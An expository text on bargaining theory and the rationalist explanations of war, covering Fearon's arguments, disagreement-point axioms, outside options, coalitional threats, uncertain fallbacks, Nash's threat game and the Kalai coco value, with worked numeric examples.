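Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. A then expects 0.7 from a war and B expects 0.5. These add up to 1.2, but the prize is worth only 1, so no division gives both sides at least what they expect from war, and neither does a lottery whose odds they agree on. The range of acceptable divisions disappears when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the total cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

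Fearon doubts that fully rational parties could be in this position without private information. He follows John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Fearon attributes much of this difference to what Japan knew about its own forces and had learned about Russia's.

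There is also some evidence for plain differences of judgement. If private information about military strength often caused these disagreements, a leader who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that the enemy was stronger than he had thought. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case of this. He suggests that the difficulty of predicting wars may be a more common cause, although he classifies this as bounded rationality.

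If beliefs differ in this way, war is Pareto-optimal, judged by each party's own beliefs. Even a perfectly enforceable agreement could not make one party better off than war would without making the other worse off. For example, if A has 0.6 of the prize and B has 0.4, both would rather fight, so war counts as a Pareto improvement on that division.

Conflict can be a Pareto improvement by the parties' own beliefs even when those beliefs are incompatible. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each, losing −5, and not fighting 0. Each prefers the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, so they cannot both be right. The three economists call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term they take from Philippe Mongin, and argue that society has no good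 reason to endorse it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces several later impossibility results about combining people's preferences to spurious unanimity.

They propose instead to apply the Pareto principle only to choices whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Society's probabilities and utilities are then weighted combinations of individual probabilities and utilities, respectively. With equal weights, A's chance of winning is 0.6, and the war is worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in total, compared with 1 for any peaceful division.

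Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a smaller change. They count one outcome as an improvement on another only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would prefer it. No such belief exists for the war, because under any shared estimate it is worth 0.8 to the two sides together. The war is therefore no longer an improvement on the 0.6 division, but the division is not an improvement on the war either, because neither party prefers it. The war remains undominated, and someone who wants to call it inefficient has to use beliefs that the parties do not share.

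### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two parties sometimes fight even when both know of a settlement they prefer to war. Suppose A and B will divide a new pie of size 1 in each of ten periods. Either can start a war at any time, which lowers each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner every remaining pie. B would win with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 from the second period onwards. Both know all of this.

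1. If B fights now, it expects half of ten pies minus the cost of the war, which is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
2. If B waits, the most A can give it in the first period is the whole pie, worth 1.
3. From the second period, A can fight for the remaining nine pies and expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1. It will not keep any promise that leaves it with less, so B can get at most 9 − 7.1 = 1.9.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 to B, and B attacks now.

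The war is worth 4 to each side, although a binding agreement to split every pie equally would give each side 5. B could also get less than 2.9. If A could make take-it-or-leave-it demands in every later period, A would take every later pie, because fighting would then have a negative payoff for B, and B would end up with only the first pie.

Fearon uses an infinite version of this model to explain preventive war. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. The two sides agree about their relative strength, and each understands what the other wants.

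Powell shows more generally that war is unavoidable if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties would save by never fighting. In the example, this amount rises by 3.1 for A, from 4 to 7.1, while the surplus is 10 − (4 + 4) = 2. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, the amount would rise by 1.3, to 5.3, and peace would become possible. A may therefore want to give away some of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensation as an example of this, since states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

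A first-strike advantage can have the same effect within a single period. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first, 0.4 if B does, and 0.6 if both attack at once, with costs of 0.1 each. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.7, and B only if its share is at least 0.5. These minimum shares are the same as in the case of different beliefs, and no division works because they add up to more than 1, but here the parties agree about the odds. If both attack, they expect 0.5 and 0.3, so both would prefer a 0.6 to 0.4 division if someone could stop them from attacking. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers without a sheriff. He thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars on their own and more often narrow the range of acceptable divisions, making other problems harder to solve.

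Some historical evidence suggests that some wars do not depend on private information. Powell argues that Britain became increasingly confident that Hitler would demand more than it was willing to concede, so uncertainty about what would satisfy him does not explain why it went to war in 1939. He also cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which argues that after a few years the two sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve but often keep fighting. Neither example proves that unenforceable promises were the cause. Fearon says that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power made it more willing to risk war in 1914, probably in combination with private information.

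These wars are all efficient only in comparison with enforceable agreements. To apply a bargaining solution to the ten-period example, an analyst therefore has to decide what S contains. If it contains every division of the pies, the Nash solution is (5, 5), which the parties cannot carry out. If it contains only what they can enforce, no point is better than (4, 4) for both, and the problem does not meet Nash's usual assumption that some agreement is better than d for both parties. The Pareto axiom cannot determine what S should contain, since it applies to whichever set the analyst has chosen.

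### Parties that value the fight itself

Fearon notes one exception to his claim that war is inefficient ex post, the case where states enjoy fighting for its own sake. In his model, such a state has a negative cost of war. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 and gains 0.3 from the fighting itself, while B still loses 0.1. War is then worth 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B, which is more in total than any division of the prize can give them. Premise 1 is therefore false, and would remain false even if the states could enforce agreements or settle the dispute by lottery. The war is efficient among all outcomes, and therefore among enforceable agreements too.

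Conflict is efficient in this model only if one side's enjoyment of fighting is at least as large as the other side's cost. If A gains only 0.05 from fighting, for example, war is worth 0.65 to A, but B would give up as much as 0.7 of the prize to avoid it. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful split that gives A between 0.65 and 0.7.

Fearon does not develop the exception, and he reports that historians of the 1904 war mostly agree that Japan was willing to compromise. A more common reason for a negative cost may be that the people who decide on a war do not bear its burdens. Fearon considers this possibility very important in practice but sets it aside because he treats each state as a single actor. If the bargaining parties are two leaders who would both gain from a war, then S contains only their utilities, and the war can be efficient for them however much it harms their soldiers and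 citizens.

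## How the agreement depends on the disagreement point

A conflict that never takes place can still affect the agreement. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions measure the parties' gains relative to d, so two parties who always settle divide the benefits according to what each would get from a strike or a war. We can see how strong this effect is by keeping S fixed and moving d.

### A better fallback

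Suppose party 1 in the standard example is a union whose strike fund raises its disagreement payoff from 0 to 2. The Nash solution now maximises (x − 2)(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, party 1 can still hope for 8, but party 2 can hope for only 5 instead of 6, because party 1 will refuse anything below 2. The gains must therefore satisfy (x − 2)/6 = y/5. The egalitarian solution requires x − 2 = y.

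| Solution | d = (0, 0) | d = (2, 0) | Increase for party 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (7, 2.5) | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (4.8, 3.6) | (5.75, 3.125) | 0.95 |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (5.33, 3.33) | 1.33 |

The union does better under all three solutions, although it never goes on strike and never spends the fund.

In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) turned this into an axiom. Disagreement point monotonicity requires that if one party's disagreement payoff rises while S and the other parties' disagreement payoffs stay the same, that party does not end up with less. All three solutions satisfy it. In *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, Bossert (1994) explains that a better fallback gives a party more bargaining power, so the party should at least not lose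 from it.

For the Nash solution with two parties, the proof is short. Let (x, y) be the solution before d₁ rises, and suppose an agreement (x′, y′) with x′ < x became the solution afterwards. The rise in d₁ reduces party 1's gain by the same amount in both agreements, so it reduces the smaller gain, at (x′, y′), by a larger proportion. Since (x, y) had the larger product of gains before the change, it still has the larger product afterwards, so (x′, y′) cannot be the new solution.

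The axiom allows a party's payoff to stay the same, and this does happen. As long as the Nash solution lies on the sloping edge of the standard example, it gives party 1

x = 6 + d₁/2 − d₂.

At d = (4, 0) party 1 reaches its cap of 8, and improving its fallback further has no effect. By the same formula, party 1 benefits when d₂ falls, so each party would like to worsen the other's fallback.

Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that the party whose fallback improves should be the only one to gain. When two parties reach efficient agreements, this follows from monotonicity, because one can gain only if the other loses. With three parties, the Nash solution can violate the requirement. Suppose two villages lie downstream from a factory. If the factory cleans the river to level t, each village gets t and the factory gets 24 − t. With d = (0, 0, 0), the Nash solution maximises t ×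 t × (24 − t), which gives t = 16. If village 1 finds another source of water worth 9 to it, the product becomes (t − 9) × t × (24 − t), and the maximising level rises to 18. Village 2 gains as much as village 1, although its fallback has not changed.

This is not obviously a fault. Under the egalitarian solution, village 1's payoff would rise from 12 to 16.5, while the other two payoffs would fall from 12 to 7.5. But the river would be equally clean for both villages, so village 2 would have to throw away more than half of the benefit.

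### Moving d towards the agreement

The Nash solution does not change if d moves directly towards it. In the standard example, d = (0, 0) leads to (6, 3), and so does every other d on the straight line from (0, 0) to (6, 3), such as (2, 1).

The Nash solution (x, y) stays the same when d moves along the line from d to (x, y). The proof of Nash's theorem used a boundary line through (x, y) that no point of S lies above. In the original units, this boundary line has slope −(y − d₂)/(x − d₁), which is the negative of the slope of the line from d to (x, y). In the standard example, the slopes are −1/2 and 1/2. Both slopes stay the same as d moves, so the proof still holds with the same boundary line.

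Suppose that if talks fail, a mediator will impose (6, 3) with probability 1/2. Failure is then worth (3, 1.5), the midpoint between the old d and the agreement. Both parties have a better fallback, but neither has gained an advantage over the other, and the Nash solution is still (6, 3).

Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, use this property, disagreement point convexity, to characterise the Nash solution without IIA. Their axioms mainly concern changes in d with S fixed. To see how such an argument can work in the standard example, suppose a rule is efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant, satisfies disagreement point convexity, and does not depend on outcomes that are worse than d for either party. Let (z₁, z₂) be the point it selects when d = (0, 0), and assume this point lies on the sloping edge with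 z₁ < 8.

1. Move d most of the way to the selected point, so that only a small fraction ε of the distance remains. By disagreement point convexity, the rule still selects (z₁, z₂).
2. The outcomes that are at least as good as the new d for both parties now form a small triangle. Party 1 can gain at most 12ε and party 2 at most 6ε.
3. If we measure party 1's gains in units of 12ε and party 2's in units of 6ε, the triangle is symmetric. The rule must therefore give each party half of its largest possible gain, which is 6ε for party 1 and 3ε for party 2.
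4. The gains from the new d to (z₁, z₂) are εz₁ and εz₂, so (z₁, z₂) must be (6, 3).

The same reasoning works for sets with a smooth curved edge, since a small enough piece of the curve is almost straight. It fails if the rule selects the corner (8, 2), because the remaining set is then not a triangle, however close d is to the corner. Ruling out that selection requires another assumption, such as continuity.

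This derivation may not persuade people who reject IIA on the grounds that unchosen options can support a party's claim. Moving d towards the agreement also changes what the parties could hope for, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on. If d moves halfway from (0, 0) to the Kalai-Smorodinsky point (4.8, 3.6), the most that party 2 could hope for falls from 6 to 4.8, while party 1 could still hope for 8. The solution then moves to (5.30, 3.35). Someone who thinks this change is reasonable will reject disagreement point convexity as well as IIA.

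The egalitarian solution satisfies disagreement point convexity, since adding the same amount to both disagreement payoffs does not change which agreement gives equal gains. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines the property with a strict form of monotonicity, under which each party loses whenever anyone else's fallback improves. Together with the paper's other axioms, these axioms yield the weighted egalitarian solutions, which divide the gains in fixed proportions. Disagreement point convexity can therefore lead to either the Nash or the egalitarian solution, depending on the other axioms, particularly whether we accept scale invariance.

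Peters and van Damme also give the first characterisation of the continuous Raiffa solution. Under this rule, d moves gradually towards the point that would give each party the most it could hope for. That point changes as d moves, so the path can curve. The solution is where the path reaches the edge of S.

### What counts as disagreement

To apply any of these results, an analyst has to know what d represents. Esteban and Sakovics describe it as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement. But the parties may remain deadlocked, an outside event may end the negotiation, or one of them may leave for a better offer, and these outcomes can have very different payoffs.

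Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, model a negotiation in which two parties take turns making offers until one of them accepts. In one version of the model, the parties want to settle because they prefer an earlier agreement to a later one. In the other, they want to settle because each refusal risks ending the talks. Both versions have a unique equilibrium. As the loss from a single refusal approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, but the right choice of d and of the utility functions depends on which of the two reasons makes the parties settle.

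Consider the version with a risk of breakdown. After each refusal, the talks end with probability p, and the parties receive b = (b₁, b₂). Otherwise, the party that refused makes the next offer. Let (u₁, u₂) be the agreement that party 1 proposes and (v₁, v₂) the one that party 2 proposes. In equilibrium, each offers the other exactly what refusing would be worth:

v₁ − b₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − b₁) and u₂ − b₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − b₂).

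It follows that (u₁ − b₁)(u₂ − b₂) = (v₁ − b₁)(v₂ − b₂), so the two proposals have the same product of gains over b. As p falls, the proposals move closer together, and they can meet only where this product is largest, which is the Nash solution with d = b.

In the standard example with b = (0, 0) and p = 0.1, party 1 proposes (6.32, 2.84) and party 2 proposes (5.68, 3.16). With p = 0.01, the proposals are (6.03, 2.98) and (5.97, 3.02), so it hardly matters who goes first. In each case the other party accepts the first offer, so the talks never break down in equilibrium, but the breakdown payoffs still determine the agreement.

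In the version where the parties dislike delay, nothing interrupts the talks, and parties who never agreed would remain deadlocked forever. The disagreement point d is the pair of payoffs they receive during the deadlock. The utilities have to represent how the parties feel about waiting rather than about gambles. If one party is more impatient, the outcome is a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient one. For example, if party 2 discounts the future at 1.5 times party 1's rate, party 1 has 0.6 of the bargaining power, and the agreement is (7.2, 2.4).

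Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, combine the two motives. Suppose that breakdowns occur at rate λ, that party i discounts the future at rate ρᵢ, and that deadlock is worth 0. The disagreement payoff to use for party i is then

λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ),

and its bargaining power is proportional to 1/(λ + ρᵢ). If a breakdown is worth (4, 0) and all three rates are equal, d is (2, 0), and the parties agree on (7, 2.5). If breakdowns are very rare compared with the cost of waiting, d approaches the deadlock payoffs. If they are the main danger, it approaches b.

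In wage talks during a strike, d should therefore reflect what each side receives while the strike lasts, such as strike pay for the workers and whatever the firm can still earn. According to the 1989 survey, economists commonly set d to the wage that workers could earn elsewhere. That wage is an outside option, which affects the agreement differently.

### Outside options

Suppose deadlock is worth (0, 0) in the standard example, but party 1 can leave at any time for a deal worth 2 with someone else. It might threaten to leave unless party 2 gives it more than 6. If party 2 refuses, party 1 will stay, because it can expect 6 from continuing the talks and only 2 from leaving. The threat is therefore not credible, and the agreement remains (6, 3).

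If the outside deal is worth 7, party 1 will leave unless it gets at least that much. Party 2 has no reason to offer more, so they agree on (7, 2.5). Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option affects the agreement only if it is better for its owner than the agreement the parties would otherwise reach, and then the owner receives exactly its value. If each party's outside option is worth more than its Nash payoff, no agreement can satisfy both, and they separate.

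An analyst who treated the option as party 1's disagreement payoff would get different answers.

| Party 1's alternative | Agreement if it is an outside option | Agreement if it is the disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (6, 3) | (7, 2.5) |
| 4 | (6, 3) | (8, 2) |
| 7 | (7, 2.5) | (8, 2) |

The same distinction matters when the alternative to agreement is war. Suppose A and B can divide a prize of size 1, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. If an incident could start the war while they are still negotiating, these payoffs are d, and the Nash solution gives A 0.7. If instead war starts only when one side chooses it, and deadlock is worth nothing to either, war is an outside option. An equal division would give A less than it expects from fighting, so B has to offer it 0.6, but no more. B keeps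 the other 0.4, which is its war payoff plus the entire 0.2 that war would destroy.

Powell (1996) models a similar choice in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*. On its turn, each side can accept an offer, make a counteroffer, or use military, legal or political power to try to impose a settlement. Imposing a settlement is costly, and each side has private information about its own costs.

The outside option principle depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the model that supports it, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other party always has a last chance to save the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein cite work by Avner Shaked on markets where a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone. The party making an offer can then threaten to leave if it is refused, and there are several equilibria, in only some of which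 the other party believes the threat. They also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a model that was not strictly comparable. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren 2009) shows that, when there is private information, a seller can even do worse if she is able to stop bargaining and sell on the open market.

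The principle is also less certain when the value of the outside option depends on another negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the first buyer, 6 to the second and nothing to the seller. In each round the seller approaches one buyer, and chance decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. If the other refuses, the next round begins. Without the second buyer, the price would be about 5. The second buyer would pay up to 6, so the principle predicts that the seller will sell to the first buyer for about 6.

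This prediction is correct if nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on the past, patient players can agree on any price from 5 to 10. The price can fall below 6 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed negotiation, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise above 6 if the high-value buyer expects that refusing an offer will make the seller spend many rounds negotiating with the other buyer before coming back.

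Abreu and Manea restore the prediction with two restrictions. After talks with a buyer fail, that buyer's chance of getting the item, relative to the other buyer's, must not increase dramatically. And the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. They consider both restrictions plausible but leave it to researchers to decide whether they fit a given market. The range of possible prices is narrower if the seller meets buyers at random instead of choosing whom to approach. In this example, the price then cannot fall below 5.5. If the second buyer's value were only 4, the price would be 5 in every equilibrium with random meetings, but could still range from 5 to 10 if the seller chose.

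### Threats by coalitions

With more than two parties, some of them may be able to make a separate deal without the others. In the model of Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), a coalition blocks an agreement if it has a separate deal that all of its members prefer. They show that their axioms single out the rule that maximises the product of the gains over d among the agreements that no coalition blocks. Like outside options, coalitional threats therefore limit which agreements are possible, but unlike d, they are not subtracted from the payoffs.

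In one example, three parties can share 1 if they all agree, parties 1 and 2 can share 0.8 without party 3, and everyone else gets 0. Without the threat from parties 1 and 2, the Nash solution would give each party a third. If these two can threaten any division of their 0.8, they must receive at least 0.8 between them, and the solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Party 3 keeps all the extra 0.2 that its participation makes possible. If we instead gave parties 1 and 2 their threat payoffs of 0.4 each and divided the remaining 0.2 equally among all three, party 3 would get only 0.067.

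Ray and Vohra also argue that a coalition's threats should be credible, meaning that its members would agree on them. By the same axioms, parties 1 and 2 would divide their 0.8 equally, so the only separate deal they can credibly threaten is (0.4, 0.4). Giving just one of them 0.4 is enough to prevent the deal, because that party no longer gains from it. The solution becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

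The result depends on the paper's "expansion axiom". Suppose a rule chooses one of two agreements, and no coalition blocks either one. The axiom requires the rule to choose the same agreement after some increase in the scale of each party's payoffs, with the threats unchanged. Scale invariance does not guarantee this, because it applies only when the threats change in the same proportion as the payoffs.

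Ray and Vohra test the axiom on the agreements (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), when parties 1 and 2 can share 2 without party 3. Suppose a rule subtracts 1, the average payoff from a separate deal, from the payoffs of parties 1 and 2, then selects the agreement with the largest product of the three parties' resulting payoffs. The products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the agreements tie. If all payoffs in the agreements double and the rule still subtracts 1, the products are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule selects only the second agreement. Every other increase in scale also breaks the tie, so the rule violates the axiom.

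The axiom matters only in cases of indifference like this one, so Ray and Vohra regard it as a weak assumption. It leaves open how to treat a single party's alternative. If d is what a party gets when nobody has made an arrangement, and the party could get more by going off alone, the higher payoff acts as a constraint. If d is the same as what the party would get alone, that payoff is subtracted. The axioms cannot determine which description fits a particular negotiation.

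### When the parties do not know d

Two firms in a patent dispute may not know which of them a court would favour. They can settle before the ruling, or wait for it and then settle with a known fallback. Suppose S is a quarter disc of radius 10, the set of all non-negative (x, y) with x² + y² ≤ 100, and d is equally likely to be (6, 0) or (0, 6).

If the firms wait and d turns out to be (6, 0), the Nash solution maximises (x − 6)y along the curve, which gives (8.73, 4.88). If d turns out to be (0, 6), the payoffs are reversed. Waiting therefore gives each firm 6.80 on average. If they settle now, using the average disagreement point (3, 3), the Nash solution gives each firm 7.07, so both do better.

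The benefit of settling early comes from the curved edge of S. The average of two different points on the curve lies inside S, so some agreement is better for both firms than waiting. If the edge were straight, the average would lie on it, and settling early could not make both better off. Every efficient and symmetric rule leads to the same conclusion here, because the uncertainty affects the two firms equally and the early agreement is the symmetric point (7.07, 7.07).

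Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe a general condition for this, disagreement point concavity. It requires that each party weakly prefers to settle immediately on the basis of the average d rather than wait until everyone knows d. If d and e are the possible disagreement points, with probabilities q and 1 − q, the rule f must satisfy

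f(S, qd + (1 − q)e) ≥ q·f(S, d) + (1 − q)·f(S, e)

for each party. Zvi Livne studied conditions of this kind in the late 1980s, as did Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*.

The egalitarian solution always satisfies the inequality. Suppose each party would gain g over the first disagreement point and h over the second. The average of the two agreements then gives each party qg + (1 − q)h more than the average disagreement point. This average is feasible because S is convex. The egalitarian solution selects the largest feasible equal gain, so it gives each party a gain of at least qg + (1 − q)h. The same argument applies to the weighted egalitarian solutions.

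The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can violate it. Suppose that in the quarter disc, d is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (6, 0), so only party 1's fallback is uncertain.

| Solution | Average payoffs from waiting | Payoffs from settling with d = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7.90, 5.98) | (7.86, 6.18) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.82, 6.11) | (7.69, 6.39) |
| Egalitarian | (8.24, 5.24) | (8.41, 5.41) |

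Under the first two solutions, party 1 would rather wait and party 2 would rather settle now. Only the egalitarian solution makes early settlement attractive to both parties.

Parties who use the Nash solution may still settle early. The comparison assumes that failing to do so would lead to d. If it would only postpone the talks, their fallback in the early talks is what they expect from waiting, (7.90, 5.98). That point lies inside S, so some early agreements, such as (7.95, 6.05), are better for both than waiting, and the Nash solution with this fallback selects one of them. Whether the firms settle before the ruling may therefore depend less on which solution they use than on what happens if the early talks fail.

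Bossert and Peters propose another test for cautious parties who do not know how likely each of two disagreement points is. Each party judges a rule by the smaller of the two gains over d that the party could receive. The rule fails if another pair of agreements, one for each disagreement point, would increase this smaller gain for everyone. With d equal to (6, 0) or (0, 6) in the quarter disc, the Nash solution gives each party a gain of 4.88 in one case and 2.73 in the other. The egalitarian solution gives each party a gain of 3.40 in both cases, so cautious parties would prefer it.

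An efficient rule passes this test exactly when, for any two disagreement points, one gives every party at least as large a gain as the other does. Such rules follow a path from d to the edge of S along which no party gains at another's expense. The egalitarian solution follows the path of equal gains. If each party instead considers only its larger possible gain, no rule passes the corresponding test.

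A random d can also come from a procedure for resolving the dispute. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, Soileau (2008) supposes that if the parties fail to agree, a fair coin decides which of them chooses the outcome. That party takes its favourite outcome but may not harm the other unless it benefits from doing so. In the standard example this leads to (8, 2) or (0, 6), so the expected payoffs from disagreement are (4, 4). That point already lies on the sloping edge, and no other agreement gives both parties at least as much.

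In the quarter disc, the coin toss is worth only (5, 5), so both parties can gain by bargaining. Soileau discards every outcome that gives either party less than 5, imagines the same coin toss over what remains, and repeats the process until a single point is left, here (7.07, 7.07). The first step follows from the parties' right to refuse, but the later steps are harder to justify. If the talks failed, the winner of the toss could choose from all of S, including the discarded outcomes, so the actual disagreement point would still be (5, 5).

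## Threats and arming: when the parties choose the disagreement point

The previous sections treated d as given, but parties who can influence d have a reason to do so before they bargain, since a party can gain from a better fallback of its own or a worse one for the other party. In the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash extended his model to situations involving threats. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later distinguished bargaining with fixed threats, in which the situation determines what happens without an agreement, from variable threats, in which each party can commit to one of several ways of retaliating.

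### Nash's threat game

The game with variable threats has three steps.

1. Each party chooses a threat and binds itself to carry it out if they fail to agree.
2. The two threats together determine d.
3. The parties bargain and reach the Nash solution of (S, d).

Both parties foresee step 3, so they choose their threats for the effect on the agreement. Suppose they can divide 10 units of transferable utility, which means something like money that they can pass to each other at a rate of one to one. The Nash solution then splits the gain over d equally, and party 1 gets

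d₁ + (10 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Party 2 gets 5 − (d₁ − d₂)/2. The split depends only on the difference between the threat payoffs, d₁ − d₂. Party 1 wants this difference to be large and party 2 wants it to be small, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. The game has a unique value if the parties can also choose their threats at random.

Suppose each party can threaten either to leave or to attack.

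| Threats | d | d₁ − d₂ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave | (2, 2) | 0 | (5, 5) |
| Only party 1 attacks | (1, −3) | 4 | (7, 3) |
| Only party 2 attacks | (−1, 1) | −2 | (4, 6) |
| Both attack | (−2, −4) | 2 | (6, 4) |

If there were nothing to negotiate, leaving would be a dominant strategy for both parties, because an attacker loses 1 unit whatever the other does. In the threat game, attacking is dominant. If party 1 attacks, it loses 1 unit and party 2 loses 5, which raises party 1's disagreement payoff relative to party 2's by 4 and its share of the agreement by 2. If party 2 attacks, it loses 1 unit and party 1 loses 3, which raises party 2's share by 1. Both therefore threaten to attack, and they agree on (6, 4).

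Nobody attacks, and the agreement is efficient. But a breakdown would now leave the parties with a total of −6 instead of 4, so they would lose 16 units relative to the agreement rather than 6.

With transferable utility, a threat benefits the party making it whenever it would hurt the other party more. Without transferable utility, the slope of the edge of S at the agreement gives the exchange rate for comparing the two parties' losses. On the sloping edge of the standard example, where party 1 gets 6 + d₁/2 − d₂, a threat benefits party 1 if it would reduce d₂ by more than half the reduction in d₁.

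### The role of binding

*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) points out that Nash needs an umpire to make the parties carry out their threats. Without one, they could reconsider after the talks failed, and both would leave. The disagreement point would then be (2, 2) and the agreement (5, 5).

The table also shows the cases where only one party can bind itself. If only party 1 can bind itself, it threatens to attack. Party 2 would leave if the talks failed, so they agree on (7, 3). If only party 2 can bind itself, they agree on (4, 6). Each party gains by binding itself whatever the other does, but party 2 gets 4 when both bind themselves and 5 when neither can.

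These gains depend on the talks succeeding. Suppose the talks break down with probability q, for some reason outside the model, and the parties then carry out their threats.

| | Expected payoffs | With q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is bound | (5 − 3q, 5 − 3q) | (4.1, 4.1) |
| Both are bound to attack | (6 − 8q, 4 − 8q) | (3.6, 1.6) |

Party 1 does better in a world with binding threats only if q is below 0.2. But it still gains by binding itself, whatever party 2 does, if q is below 2/3, and party 2 gains by binding itself if q is below 1/2. If q is between 0.2 and 0.5, both therefore bind themselves even though both would be better off if neither could. The threat game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and neither party can escape it by giving up its threat alone.

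Even when talks always succeed, the Nash solution with threats can leave a party worse off than an equilibrium of the game without bargaining, as Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Suppose party 1's attack would reduce party 2's payoff by 11 units instead of 5. If both threaten to attack, d is (−2, −10), and they agree on (9, 1). Without negotiation, both would have left and party 2 would have received 2. Once party 1 has committed to its threat, party 2 cannot return to that outcome by refusing to talk.

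Treutlein studies cooperation between agents who cannot communicate and reach a compromise only by reasoning about each other. He leaves open whether threats are relevant to such agents. He thinks coercion should not matter, because nobody makes an explicit threat, but the agents do not bargain explicitly either, and he still uses bargaining theory to model them.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2013) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide for two parties with transferable utility and full information. Nash, Howard Raiffa, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal had each proposed a game like the one above with a different bargaining solution in step 3. When the edge of S is a line along which one party gains exactly what the other loses, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gain equally.

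Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai also found a direct formula for the common solution. If some combination of actions gives the parties u₁ and u₂, these payoffs are the sum of two parts:

(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂)/2) + ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2).

The parties have identical interests in the first part and opposite interests in the second. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, gives each party its payoff from the best outcome of the first part plus its payoff from the second when both play as well as they can. In the attack example, the first part is worth 5 to each party and the second is worth 1 to party 1 and −1 to party 2, so the coco value is (6, 4). *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) notes that both parts are easy to compute, so the coco value is too.

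The working paper, Kalai and Kalai (2011), illustrates the formula with two hot-dog sellers. Each chooses between the airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where they buy 100. If both choose the same place, they split its customers. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2.

| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at the airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
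| Seller 1 at the beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The largest total is 240, so the first part is worth 120 to each seller. In the second part, both sellers go to the beach, where seller 1 earns 50 less than seller 2, so this part is worth −25 to seller 1 and 25 to seller 2. Adding the two parts gives the coco value, (95, 145). To achieve it, seller 1 goes to the airport, seller 2 goes to the beach, and seller 2 pays seller 1 $55.

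This example involves no malice, since both sellers would go to the beach even without a deal. The formula also covers private information that the parties can check afterwards. Suppose the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, both equally likely, and only seller 1 knows the weather in advance. The expected total rises to 260 and the coco value becomes (115, 145), so seller 1 receives the entire value of its forecast.

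### Why more options help

With full information, Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms. These require that the outcome is efficient and that adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. Adding or removing an action that duplicates a mixture of other actions must not change the value. A party that would be ahead of the other in every outcome must not end up behind, and losing an action must never help a party. A sixth axiom, for private information, requires that knowing less never helps a party.

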